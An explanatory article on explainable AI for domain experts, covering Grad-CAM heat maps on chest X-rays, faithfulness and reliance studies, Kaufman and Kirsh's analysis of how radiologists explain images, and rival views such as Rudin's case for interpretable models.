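# Explanations of AI decisions that match how domain experts reason

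## AI explanations and the experts who use them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) trace the name to the expert systems of about half a century ago and describe current work as a second wave, set off by the spread of machine learning. Expert systems followed rules that people had written and could read, whereas modern neural networks learn from examples and have no such rules to inspect.

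Much of the demand for explanations comes from fields where an AI system advises a trained professional who makes the final decision. These expert users, such as radiologists and air traffic controllers, know their field but usually know little about AI. A matched explanation uses the same vocabulary, evidence and order of steps as expert users do, and fits the task they are doing. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, proposed such explanations after observing how radiologists explain X-rays to one another, and suggested that the idea could also apply to autonomous driving and security. Researchers still dispute whether anyone can record expert reasoning well enough, whether an explanation in expert terms can accurately describe a model that works differently, and whether such explanations improve experts' decisions.

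### A chest X-ray with a heat map

Kaufman and Kirsh illustrate current practice with an example display. A classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns the line "Pulmonary edema, p = 0.824" and a copy of the image under a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most affected the output. Pulmonary edema is fluid in the lungs, often caused by heart trouble. A radiologist looking at this display has to decide whether to report edema, and on what grounds.

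The image comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a paper that describes a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients and a model trained on it to estimate the probability of 14 observations, including edema. The model was right about this X-ray, but two radiologists had marked edema as absent or unlikely. The person who most needed the model's advice had therefore already looked at the X-ray and missed the edema.

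Irvin and colleagues took their training labels from written radiology reports, and for edema their final model counted hedged phrases such as "possible mild pulmonary edema" as positive. The 0.824 therefore partly reflects how radiologists word their doubts. It also measures how strongly the model favours an answer, not how reliable that answer is. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Durak, Bagci and colleagues, warns that a model can attach a high probability to a wrong prediction. Irvin and colleagues' model also had no access to the patient's history or earlier images, which a radiologist would normally consult.

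### How Grad-CAM produces the overlay

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method behind the overlay. The name is short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping. The method works on convolutional networks, which are image classifiers that pass many small filters over a picture in successive layers. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that show how strongly the filter responded at each location.

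1. Pass the image through the network and take the score $y^c$ for the class of interest $c$, here edema.
2. For each feature map $A^k$, compute how much the score would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. This is the gradient. Average it over all $Z$ cells to get one weight per map: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set every negative total to zero: $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.
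4. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image, colour it, and lay it on top.

Step 3 discards information. For example, if two feature maps have the values 2 and 3 in a cell, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.4, the total is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the cell goes blank. A cell where no filter responded also goes blank, so the radiologist cannot tell evidence against edema from a lack of evidence.

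The grid is also coarse, 14 cells by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. They concede that such a map can locate a cat without making clear why the network classified it as a "tiger cat" in particular. To address this, they offered a sharper overlay that picks out details such as stripes, and a variant that reverses the gradient to mark regions that count against the answer. The edema display has neither. It marks a place, and the radiologist must work out what is visible there and why it means edema, which is the core of Kaufman and Kirsh's complaint.

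### Other forms of explanation

Feature scores measure how much each input, such as a laboratory value or a patch of an image, contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. Case-based explanations retrieve examples from the training data that resemble the present case and received the same output. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result, for instance that a mammogram would have been rated low risk instead of high if the lesion had been smaller and smoother. Concept-based explanations report whether the model's output depends on features that people have names for, such as the spiky margin of a nodule. Written rationales give reasons in prose, and language models now generate them alongside their answers.

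Most AI explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them for an opaque model. Liao and Varshney point out that most post-hoc methods approximate the model and can misdescribe it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups the audience for AI explanations by what people know and what they are trying to do. Developers know the model well but the field of use poorly, and they want to find and fix faults. Auditors know something about both and check for fairness and compliance. Expert users, called operators in the paper, know the field deeply but know little about the model, and they have a decision to make. Affected people, such as patients, often lack both kinds of knowledge and may want to understand or contest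 a result.

Selvaraju and colleagues give a good example of how developers use heat maps. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The training images mostly showed male doctors and female nurses. After the researchers balanced the images, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%. They did not have to decide a single case under time pressure. Dhar and colleagues list gradient-based methods as best suited to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals as better suited to operators. By that classification, the edema display gives radiologists a tool better suited to developers. The classification is a design judgement, though, and some evidence from radiologists (below) is more favorable to heat maps.

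Even one expert user has several tasks. The radiologist may want to decide whether to accept the advice on this patient, or to find out whether the tool has a systematic fault. A trainee may want to learn what edema looks like. Someone will also have to justify the diagnosis to the physician who ordered the X-ray, and pointing to an area the software coloured red is a poor justification. Liao and Varshney describe interviews with 20 designers that produced more than 50 questions users ask of AI systems, grouped into nine categories. The questions include why the system gave this output, why it did not give another, what would happen if the input changed, and how well the system performs in general. A heat map addresses the first question but does little to answer the others.

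*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments with a simulated diagnostic system in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility is dangerous. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person.

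An explanation can be faithful to the model but implausible to an expert, or the reverse. Some models that detect a collapsed lung have learned to respond to the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map centred on the drain would be faithful but implausible to a radiologist, and it would be very useful because it would expose the fault. It is worse when the map covers the diseased area but the model relied on something else. A radiologist cannot detect this by looking at the map, since a sound model would produce the same one.

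For that reason, expert approval doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps, all from correctly classified images, and rated their plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5. This means the maps generally highlighted the areas clinicians expected. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness. They masked patches of an image, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared the result with the heat map. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was better than the older methods they tested but far below a perfect 1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

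An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answers.

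### Trust, reliance and a hundred cases

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that a person's stated trust is a poor guide to whether they rely on a system appropriately.

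An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A radiologist checks 100 X-rays for edema with help from an AI that is right about 80 of them. Because each X-ray either shows edema or doesn't, overruling the AI corrects an error in the 20 cases where it is wrong and introduces one in the 80 where it is right.

| Invented example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases): radiologist follows it | 64 | 70 |
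| AI wrong (20 cases): radiologist overrules it | 12 | 6 |
| Cases in which radiologist and AI agree | 64 + 8 = 72 | 70 + 14 = 84 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 70 + 6 = 76 |

The explanation raises the radiologist's agreement with the AI from 72 cases to 84, but accuracy does not change. The radiologist has become more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers using a questionnaire might well record this as a gain in trust.

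Accuracy can mislead in the other direction. If the radiologist gave up judging and followed the AI every time, they would score 80, better than either column. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in most earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was more accurate than the people. Anything that increased agreement with the AI therefore raised the score, and the AI alone would have scored higher still. They ran experiments with 1,626 people on review-sentiment and logic questions, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations often increased accuracy when the AI was right and decreased it when the AI was wrong, with little net change compared with displaying only the AI's confidence.

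Those participants were lay people. With experts, the overall effect can be the opposite. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays, some with the AI's prediction alone and some with a heat map added. The heat-map group followed correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4%) and overruled wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%). Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without lesions, was 83.8% against 79.1%. At those rates, correct decisions in the invented hundred cases would rise from about 69 to 76. Because the AI there is right four times in five, each percentage point gained in following its correct predictions makes up for a loss of up to four points in overruling its wrong ones. That loss would matter more with a weaker AI, or where one missed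 error could do serious harm.

Written explanations can have a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that they made people more likely to follow the AI, but found no evidence that the increase was larger for correct advice than for incorrect advice. People overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

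Total agreement with the AI is a crude measure because it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer unaided. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, participants therefore make one decision before seeing the advice and another afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people correct a mistake after seeing correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about radiologists or controllers. Asking experts how an explanation affected them won't fill this gap, because they may not notice the effect. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found that the type of explanation changed physicians' performance on chest X-rays, and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of it.

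### What changes from one safety-critical field to another

A field is safety-critical when a wrong decision can kill or injure people, or do comparable damage. Radiology, air traffic control, driving and much security work are safety-critical, but they leave very different amounts of time to read an explanation. A radiologist can go back to the image or order a CT scan. A controller with two aircraft converging has to act before they meet, and a driver may have a second or two.

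Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three radiology departments in a large US hospital. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly worked the results into their decisions. They did so by checking the AI's claims against their own, which added to an already excessive workload. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

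Experts also differ in how accountable they are, and so in how much they need reasons that will satisfy someone else. A radiologist is professionally responsible for the diagnosis, but the hospital or the manufacturer may share legal liability for harm, depending on the country. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed that duty until August 2028 for AI built into medical devices. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but this right does not cover medical devices, as Durak, Bagci and colleagues note in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*.

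## How radiologists explain X-rays, and the design principle drawn from it

A radiologist giving a colleague a second opinion on an X-ray normally points to part of the image, names what is visible there and says what it means for the patient. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, recorded 13 radiology practitioners giving such explanations and contrasted them with the heat maps that AI systems produce. In a 2023 paper, they drew a general design principle from the same study: an explanation should follow the way users reason and support the task they are doing.

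### Thirteen radiologists and an imagined listener

Seven of the participants were attending radiologists (fully qualified specialists) and six were residents (doctors still training in the specialty). All worked in large US hospital systems, and their experience ranged from the first year of residency to 25 years. In a 90-minute video session, each participant looked at about 12 chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients and explained them aloud, as if someone had asked for a second opinion. The researchers told them that every patient had symptoms such as cough, fever and shortness of breath.

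Before each X-ray, Kaufman and Kirsh told participants which listener to imagine: another attending, a resident or a medical student. They showed half of the images again with a different listener, which let them compare explanations of the same X-ray. The explanations were one-way, to match AI systems that allowed no dialogue. Participants said the arrangement felt natural.

Kaufman and Kirsh then transcribed the explanations and divided them into segments, each a word or short phrase that conveys one kind of information. They identified technical terms with standard radiology glossaries and scored uncertainty with an existing list of hedging phrases from clinical documents.

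### One explanation in seven parts

They found seven kinds of segment and illustrated them with a short, simplified explanation of a single X-ray.

1. "This blob" picks out a region of the image, usually together with a gesture. The listener now knows where to look, which is about as far as a heat map goes.
2. "A ground glass opacity" gives the region its technical name. Radiologists call this a finding, a description of what is visible. The speaker adds "by the hazy shape" for a listener who might not see why the blob deserves that name. Kaufman and Kirsh call such an addition an elaboration.
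3. "An infection like COVID" is the impression, which is what the finding means in terms of disease. The speaker supports it by mentioning the pandemic, evidence that comes from outside the image. When no single impression stands out, a radiologist gives a differential, a list of diagnoses that would fit.
4. "I'd order a follow-up CT" is the next step.
5. "Might be", said of the ground glass opacity, is a hedge.
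6. "If it's an artifact" raises an alternative, that the imaging process produced the blob and the lung is normal there.
7. The speaker would then check the lung apices, the tops of the lungs. This is advice about how to read an X-ray, and Kaufman and Kirsh call it a process elaboration.

Radiologists tend to start with the region, then give the finding, the impression and the next step, moving from what anyone could see to what only a doctor would conclude. They can add hedges, alternatives and advice about method at any point.

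Naming a finding helps radiologists decide what else to look for, because they associate the name with possible causes. For example, they know that ground glass opacities can come from infection, chronic disease of the lung tissue or acute damage to the air sacs. A red patch on a heat map has no such associations.

The position of a hedge also shows what a radiologist is unsure about. A radiologist who says "this might be ground glass" doubts whether the finding is real, while one who says "this is ground glass, possibly from COVID" doubts only its cause. A single figure such as "p = 0.824" merges these doubts, although, as Kaufman and Kirsh point out, they have very different consequences for what to do next.

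### What changed with the listener

Participants expected some listeners to know far more radiology terms than others. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated attendings' knowledge at 6.2 on average, residents' at 4.7 and students' at 2.0. Their explanations differed accordingly.

| Average per explanation | To an attending | To a resident | To a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
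| Finding terms | 1.72 | 2.13 | 2.64 |
| Finding elaborations | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| Impression terms | 3.21 | 3.53 | 4.31 |
| Impression elaborations | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| Next steps | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Hedging (weighted score) | 7.95 | 10.40 | 12.72 |
| Process elaborations | 0.31 | 0.53 | 2.67 |

Participants gave students explanations about two and a half times as long as those they gave attendings. Most of the extra words explained how to recognise a finding (finding elaborations) or how to read an X-ray (process elaborations), both of which rose roughly eightfold. The number of finding terms rose by only half, so students were told only a little more about what else was in the image.

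The hedging scores are harder to interpret. They rose with the length of the explanation, but more slowly. The score per 100 words was about 7.2 for attendings, 6.9 for residents and 4.5 for students. The method may explain part of this drop, since Kaufman and Kirsh counted each term only once, even if it was repeated. Still, the figures don't suggest that radiologists speak more tentatively to beginners.

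The comparison between attendings and residents matters more for AI systems that advise experts, but the evidence from it is weak. All eight averages were higher for residents, but only the difference in finding elaborations was statistically significant, and one significant result among eight could be chance. Kaufman and Kirsh suggest that the groups differed little because residents are already near-experts and COVID-19 was so common at the time that everyone knew what it looked like. A rarer disease might have produced larger differences. The study supports giving students a different explanation from specialists, but it provides little evidence on whether specialists with different experience need different ones.

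Among attendings, participants rarely explained how they had recognised a finding (0.23 elaborations per explanation), but they still often explained what it implied about the disease (1.59). If they judged their colleagues' needs correctly, an AI explanation for specialists should focus on how a finding supports the diagnosis.

### The argument for matched explanations

Kaufman and Kirsh's case for building explanations on this pattern can be set out in four steps.

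1. Experts accept a colleague's conclusion by checking the evidence for it. They look where the colleague points, recognise the feature and follow the reasoning to the diagnosis. The order matters because each step depends on the one before.
2. A heat map marks places but does not name what is there, indicate where to look first, or relate one region to another or to the patient's condition.
3. A radiologist who has only a heat map therefore cannot check the AI's reasons and must either trust the output or do the whole reading again.
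4. AI explanations should therefore give evidence in the form and order that users employ, and include what their current task requires.

The most persuasive reason to explain AI decisions this way is that it could help radiologists catch errors. Suppose an AI reports COVID-19 and its heat map highlights a blob on the X-ray. If the blob is an artifact, the radiologist can't tell from the map whether the AI has mistaken it for disease. If the AI instead reports "ground glass opacity here, suggesting infection", the radiologist can look, see an artifact, and reject the conclusion at the step where it went wrong. Kaufman and Kirsh call this cross-examining the system. They expect it to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability.

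An AI system could explain an X-ray as radiologists do by directing attention to regions in sequence, naming the findings, showing how several findings together support an impression, and proposing a next step. Some of the material for this already exists in experts' labels on training images, which often record doubts and absent findings as well as diagnoses. The system could show a short version first and give more detail on request, so that busy radiologists don't have too much to read.

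The study directly supports only the description of how radiologists explain X-rays. No participant saw an AI explanation, no real listener heard the radiologists' explanations, and nobody used an explanation to make a decision. The word counts reflect what radiologists believe attendings, residents and students need, which may differ from what would help them. The link to trust is also an inference, since Kaufman and Kirsh did not measure anyone's trust in an AI.

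Some evidence also goes against the harshest view of heat maps. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate than those who saw only the AI's prediction. Kaufman and Kirsh's counts suggest a possible reason. If attendings seldom need help recognising a finding, a heat map that shows them where to look may be enough, because they can name and interpret the finding themselves. A heat map would help least when a radiologist looks at the right place and still doesn't see the problem, as may have happened with the edema that two radiologists missed.

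The design principle's premises raise two further difficulties. Kaufman and Kirsh acknowledge that an AI may respond to subtle shading that has no name in radiology. It is then unclear what an explanation that matches radiologists' reasoning could truthfully include. Experts may also explain a conclusion differently from how they reached it, since, as *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) points out, very little of the brain's processing reaches consciousness.

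### One X-ray, three tasks

The requirement that an explanation fit the task is easy to overlook, but it can change the explanation as much as the requirement about reasoning. In the example of the X-ray with the hazy blob, an attending who wants a second opinion has already read the image, so a useful explanation would be short. It would state where the AI detects ground glass, why it rates infection as more likely than an artifact, and its confidence in each. The attending can compare this with their own reading and find where the two disagree.

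A student looking at the same X-ray needs to learn what makes a hazy patch ground glass, what similar-looking patches would mean, and how to search a chest X-ray without missing one. An attending would find most of this distracting. Kaufman and Kirsh argue that novices treat an explanation as a chance to learn, and may want knowledge unrelated to the current patient.

Someone planning the next step wants to know whether to order a CT scan and which result would change the treatment. The hazy texture matters to them only if it affects that choice.

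In *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who order X-rays and act on the reports. Both groups said that radiologists most often explain a result by comparing the X-ray with the patient's earlier images or with another kind of scan. Xie and colleagues call this justification, because it uses evidence from outside the image to show that a result is right. They use "explanation" only for an account of how the AI got from the image to the result. In their view, radiologists need more explanation and referring physicians need more justification. The physicians also said they would be more likely to want reasons when the AI contradicted their own hypothesis, so a system might do well to give few reasons until that happens.

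Xie and colleagues then built a prototype with three linked levels, which correspond closely to Kaufman and Kirsh's region, finding and impression. A user who clicked on "pneumonia" could see which observations supported it and where they were in the image. Four doctors and two students tried the prototype and rated comparisons with other images most helpful. They also valued the marks showing where the AI had looked, but were more doubtful about the impressions, which one of them thought made diagnosis look simpler than it is. These results partly support layered explanations, but suggest that users value location and comparison more than one would expect from Kaufman and Kirsh's argument. The test was small, and the researchers had written much of the explanatory content by hand from medical guidelines, with a radiologist checking it. The test therefore shows what doctors might like if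 an AI could produce such explanations.

### Birdwatchers and a Turing test for explanations

In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), including Kaufman, argued that AI systems should produce explanations like those of experts. They proposed judging them with a version of the Turing test. In Turing's original test, a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In this version, a system would succeed if its explanations were indistinguishable from those of human experts.

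Bird guides and medical journals explain images with arrows and labels, and hardly ever use heat maps. In an interview, an expert birdwatcher identified a Bell's vireo by circling its legs, bill, eye area, wings and tail, and describing what was distinctive about each. For instance, the legs were thicker than a warbler's, which showed that the bird was a vireo, and the faint markings around the eye helped show which kind of vireo. The expert also named the species most easily confused with it and explained how that one would look.

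To find out what experts prefer, Pazzani and colleagues showed 21 expert birdwatchers bird photographs annotated with either Grad-CAM heat maps or labelled arrows like those in a guidebook. On a scale from 1 to 7, the birdwatchers gave the arrows a median of 7 for emphasising the right areas and 6.5 for whether they would recommend them for identifying birds. The heat maps got 3 and 2. However, people had used expert knowledge to place the arrows, whereas an algorithm had generated the heat maps, so the birdwatchers may have been objecting to the areas Grad-CAM highlighted as much as to the format.

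A second experiment removed that problem. In it, 336 undergraduates who were not expert birdwatchers had to learn to tell apart three pairs of similar species, such as the western grebe and Clark's grebe. They guessed the species in a photograph and then saw the right answer. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw labelled arrows pointing to the distinguishing features, and another saw heat maps over the same features. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand to mark exactly the right places. Students moved on to the next pair once they had correctly identified 9 out of 10 consecutive photographs.

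The students with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer photographs to reach that standard. Those with heat maps did no better than those with no explanation, even though their heat maps were ideal. This result is the strongest experimental evidence for Kaufman and Kirsh's claim that marking a place without explaining its meaning is not enough. But it applies most directly to teaching, because the students were novices learning a category and none had to decide whether to accept an AI's advice. An expert who can already tell the two grebe species apart might gain much less from the labels.

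In a related study, *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani altered heat maps made with LIME to bring them closer to expert explanations. One version averaged the maps from 11 networks to include features that a single network might ignore. Another subtracted the evidence for the most similar species, leaving only the features that distinguished the bird. Expert birdwatchers preferred both to the standard maps, but neither significantly improved their accuracy in naming the species. Accuracy was 91.3% with the averaged maps against 90.1% with the standard ones, and 86.0% with the contrasting maps against 84.9%. Accuracy was already so high that there was little room for improvement, but the experts' preference would have been a poor guide to whether the new maps helped.

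The Turing test for explanations has a similar weakness. It measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and passing it would not show that anyone made better decisions. Pazzani and colleagues deliberately accept part of this weakness. After finding that two networks trained on the same data each relied on a different field mark, they argued that birdwatchers should hear about both marks, because birdwatchers care more about identifying the bird than about how one network works. That choice is reasonable for a field guide but riskier for a radiologist who needs to know whether to trust a particular output.

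Pazzani and colleagues also conceded that the full test might be premature, since existing systems were so far from what experts produce. In the meantime, they suggested asking experts to mark the important regions of an image and measuring how much an AI's highlighted regions overlap with them. The usual formula is the Dice coefficient, $D = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$, where $A$ is the expert's region and $B$ is the AI's. If the expert marks 200 pixels, the AI marks 300 and they share 100, then $D = 200/500 = 0.4$. A perfect match scores 1. This would let developers compare methods without running the full test, but a high score means only that the AI highlights what experts consider important.

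An expert reading an X-ray, like one identifying a bird, looks at a still image and names visible features. Driving and much security work involve events that unfold over time, often under pressure. Extending the design principle to those fields is a conjecture. Kaufman and Kirsh wrote only that mapping human reasoning "may lead to" better explanations there, and they did not test this in either field. Pazzani and colleagues proposed, as future work, that researchers record driving instructors explaining their decisions.

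### Matching how experts should reason

Experts make characteristic mistakes, and an explanation that follows their habits could reinforce those mistakes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a framework to address this in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*. It separates how people ought to reason from how they actually reason, including their errors. Designers first work out what users are trying to establish and which mistakes they are prone to, then choose explanations that support good reasoning and counteract those mistakes.

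The hypothetico-deductive method is the model of good reasoning for doctors. A doctor using it forms a hypothesis from the observations, works out what else should be true if it is correct, and looks for evidence that would refute it. Wang and colleagues proposed remedies for several common biases. A doctor who settles on one diagnosis too early might benefit from seeing how the same evidence bears on other diagnoses. One who overestimates how likely a memorable disease is could be shown how common it is. They recommended showing the findings before the AI's diagnosis to a doctor who tends to look only for confirming evidence.

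That last recommendation rests on earlier research in which expert doctors tended to reason forward from findings to a diagnosis, while novices started with a diagnosis and searched for findings to fit it. It also conflicts with common practice, as in the edema display, which shows a diagnosis and a probability at once, with no findings. Kaufman and Kirsh's sequence from region to finding to impression would fit Wang and colleagues' recommendation much better.

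The two approaches can still conflict. One of Kaufman and Kirsh's participants described forming a hypothesis from the patient's clinical situation and then searching the X-ray for evidence for or against it. Another looked first for areas that seemed abnormal. An explanation matched to the first radiologist's habits might begin with the diagnosis, which Wang and colleagues advise against. Designers who want to follow expert reasoning therefore have to choose between copying what experts do and supporting what they would do at their best.

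Wang and colleagues tried out their framework with an experimental intensive care tool. It predicted diagnoses from a patient's first 24 hours of vital signs and offered several kinds of explanation, including the influence of each vital sign and rules describing what would have changed the prediction. Fourteen hospital clinicians used it to diagnose one or two patients each while thinking aloud. Most chose not to look at the AI's diagnosis until they had formed their own. One clinician, after seeing that the tool had been right about his first patient, looked at its diagnosis first for his second patient and got the diagnosis wrong. The clinicians moved back and forth between findings and hypotheses, and often preferred checking the raw data to relying on the AI's account of it. Some found it odd that the tool treated related measurements separately. In one case, one of the two blood pressure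 readings appeared to count as evidence for a heart attack and the other as evidence against it.

These observations make the framework more concrete, but they come from sessions of about half an hour with clinicians who averaged 2.9 years of experience. The researchers did not measure whether the explanations improved diagnosis, and a single clinician's error is weak evidence about the effect of order. Liao and Varshney describe the theory-driven approach as promising but still at an early stage, and think the main difficulty is turning theories of reasoning into working designs.

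### Explanations written by generative AI

When Kaufman and Kirsh ran their study, producing a fluent explanation in a radiologist's vocabulary was technically difficult. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose using them for what they call Explanatory AI. It would answer "Why does this make sense?" in the user's professional terms, rather than "How did the algorithm decide?", as conventional explanations do.

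Meske and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends changing a patient's dose of medication. A conventional display might list scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function, but a practitioner would want to know why the change makes clinical sense for this patient. Their design also takes the user's task into account. One of their mockups, an assistant for wound care, has a "Help me now" button for immediate advice and a "Teach me why" button for learning. The assistant recommends a dressing, gives the clinical reasons and supplies text for the patient's record.

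This design principle goes well beyond Kaufman and Kirsh in one respect. It allows an Explanatory AI system to explain the relevant medical knowledge instead of drawing its explanation from the model that made the recommendation. This makes explanations much easier to produce, and also makes it easier to give a good clinical argument for a recommendation that the model reached on other grounds.

Meske and colleagues try to prevent this by separating several standards that an explanation might have to meet. Besides making sense to the user, it should be factually correct, consistent with professional knowledge and useful for the decision. It should also be faithful. When a system explains another model's output, this means that any factor it presents as decisive was decisive for that model. The system may leave out minor factors but must never invent a reason. It should normally withhold explanations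 it cannot verify, and the checks should become stricter as the stakes rise. These rules are sensible, but they leave open the hard problem of finding out which factors were decisive in an opaque model.

The evidence for the proposal comes from interviews with six AI experts and from interviews with and observation of six nursing staff in German home care. The nursing staff wanted advice that sounded like a colleague's and related to the patient they were caring for, and showed no interest in how the algorithm worked. That fits Kaufman and Kirsh's view of what practitioners need. However, Meske and colleagues did not test their mockups with users. They also observed that some staff felt more confident after a short, assured explanation even when they did not fully understand the system's logic, which is a reason for caution.

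## Three rival views of what an explanation should do

Kaufman and Kirsh's design principle has three main rivals. Some researchers think an explanation should show what the model computed, even if experts find it unfamiliar. Others think the explanation should help experts test their own decisions, and would have the AI withhold its recommendation. A third group would teach experts the machine's concepts instead of translating those concepts into terms experts already use.

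### Showing what the model computed

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network that learned to respond to the word "portable" on chest X-rays. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease even though it doesn't describe the lungs. Suppose a language model explained this network's output as "patchy opacity in the right lung, suggesting pneumonia". A radiologist who saw a patchy opacity there would agree with the explanation and trust the network, although it had relied on the word. A heat map centred on the word would expose the fault, like the heat map centred on the chest drain.

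Rudin objects to every method that uses a second model to explain an opaque one. She argues that such an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. It may also reproduce the model's outputs while depending on different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of the score, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

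An explanation can leave out detail without being false, as a radiologist's always does, so the argument about perfect faithfulness proves less than it seems to. The COMPAS example is more worrying, because the explanation gives a reason the model may never have used. Rudin adds that even an accurate explanation can give too little information to be useful. For one photograph of a dog, she shows two heat maps that look essentially the same, though one marks evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other marks evidence that it is a flute.

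She proposes using interpretable models, whose explanations are the computation itself. One such model predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

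Rudin also gives a technical reason to expect simple, accurate models in other fields. On any finite dataset, many models may come close to the best achievable accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. A model $f$ belongs to the set if its error $L(f)$ satisfies $L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon$, where $L^*$ is the lowest error that anyone has found and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. This makes a readable model plausible for many tasks but doesn't guarantee one for any particular task.

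Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of this rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that few black boxes would pass. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, however, notes that many of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration may be black boxes, so a duty to explain them would only produce more of the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin distrusts.

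X-rays are a harder case than arrest records, because a short list of rules about pixels would mean nothing to anyone. For images, Rudin starts from how people explain them to one another, by pointing to parts and saying why they matter. Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that works in a similar way. It learns typical parts of each bird species, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, looks for similar parts in a new photograph, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These similarities both explain the choice and determine it. The networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

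This puts Rudin close to Kaufman and Kirsh. She differs mainly in requiring the model itself to reason from parts to conclusion, whereas a separate system that only produced explanations in that form could satisfy their principle. Supporters of matching can accept most of her case by building experts' features into the model. They would still have to check that each feature means the same thing in the model as it does to experts, because the bird network learns its own measure of similarity, which may differ from a birdwatcher's.

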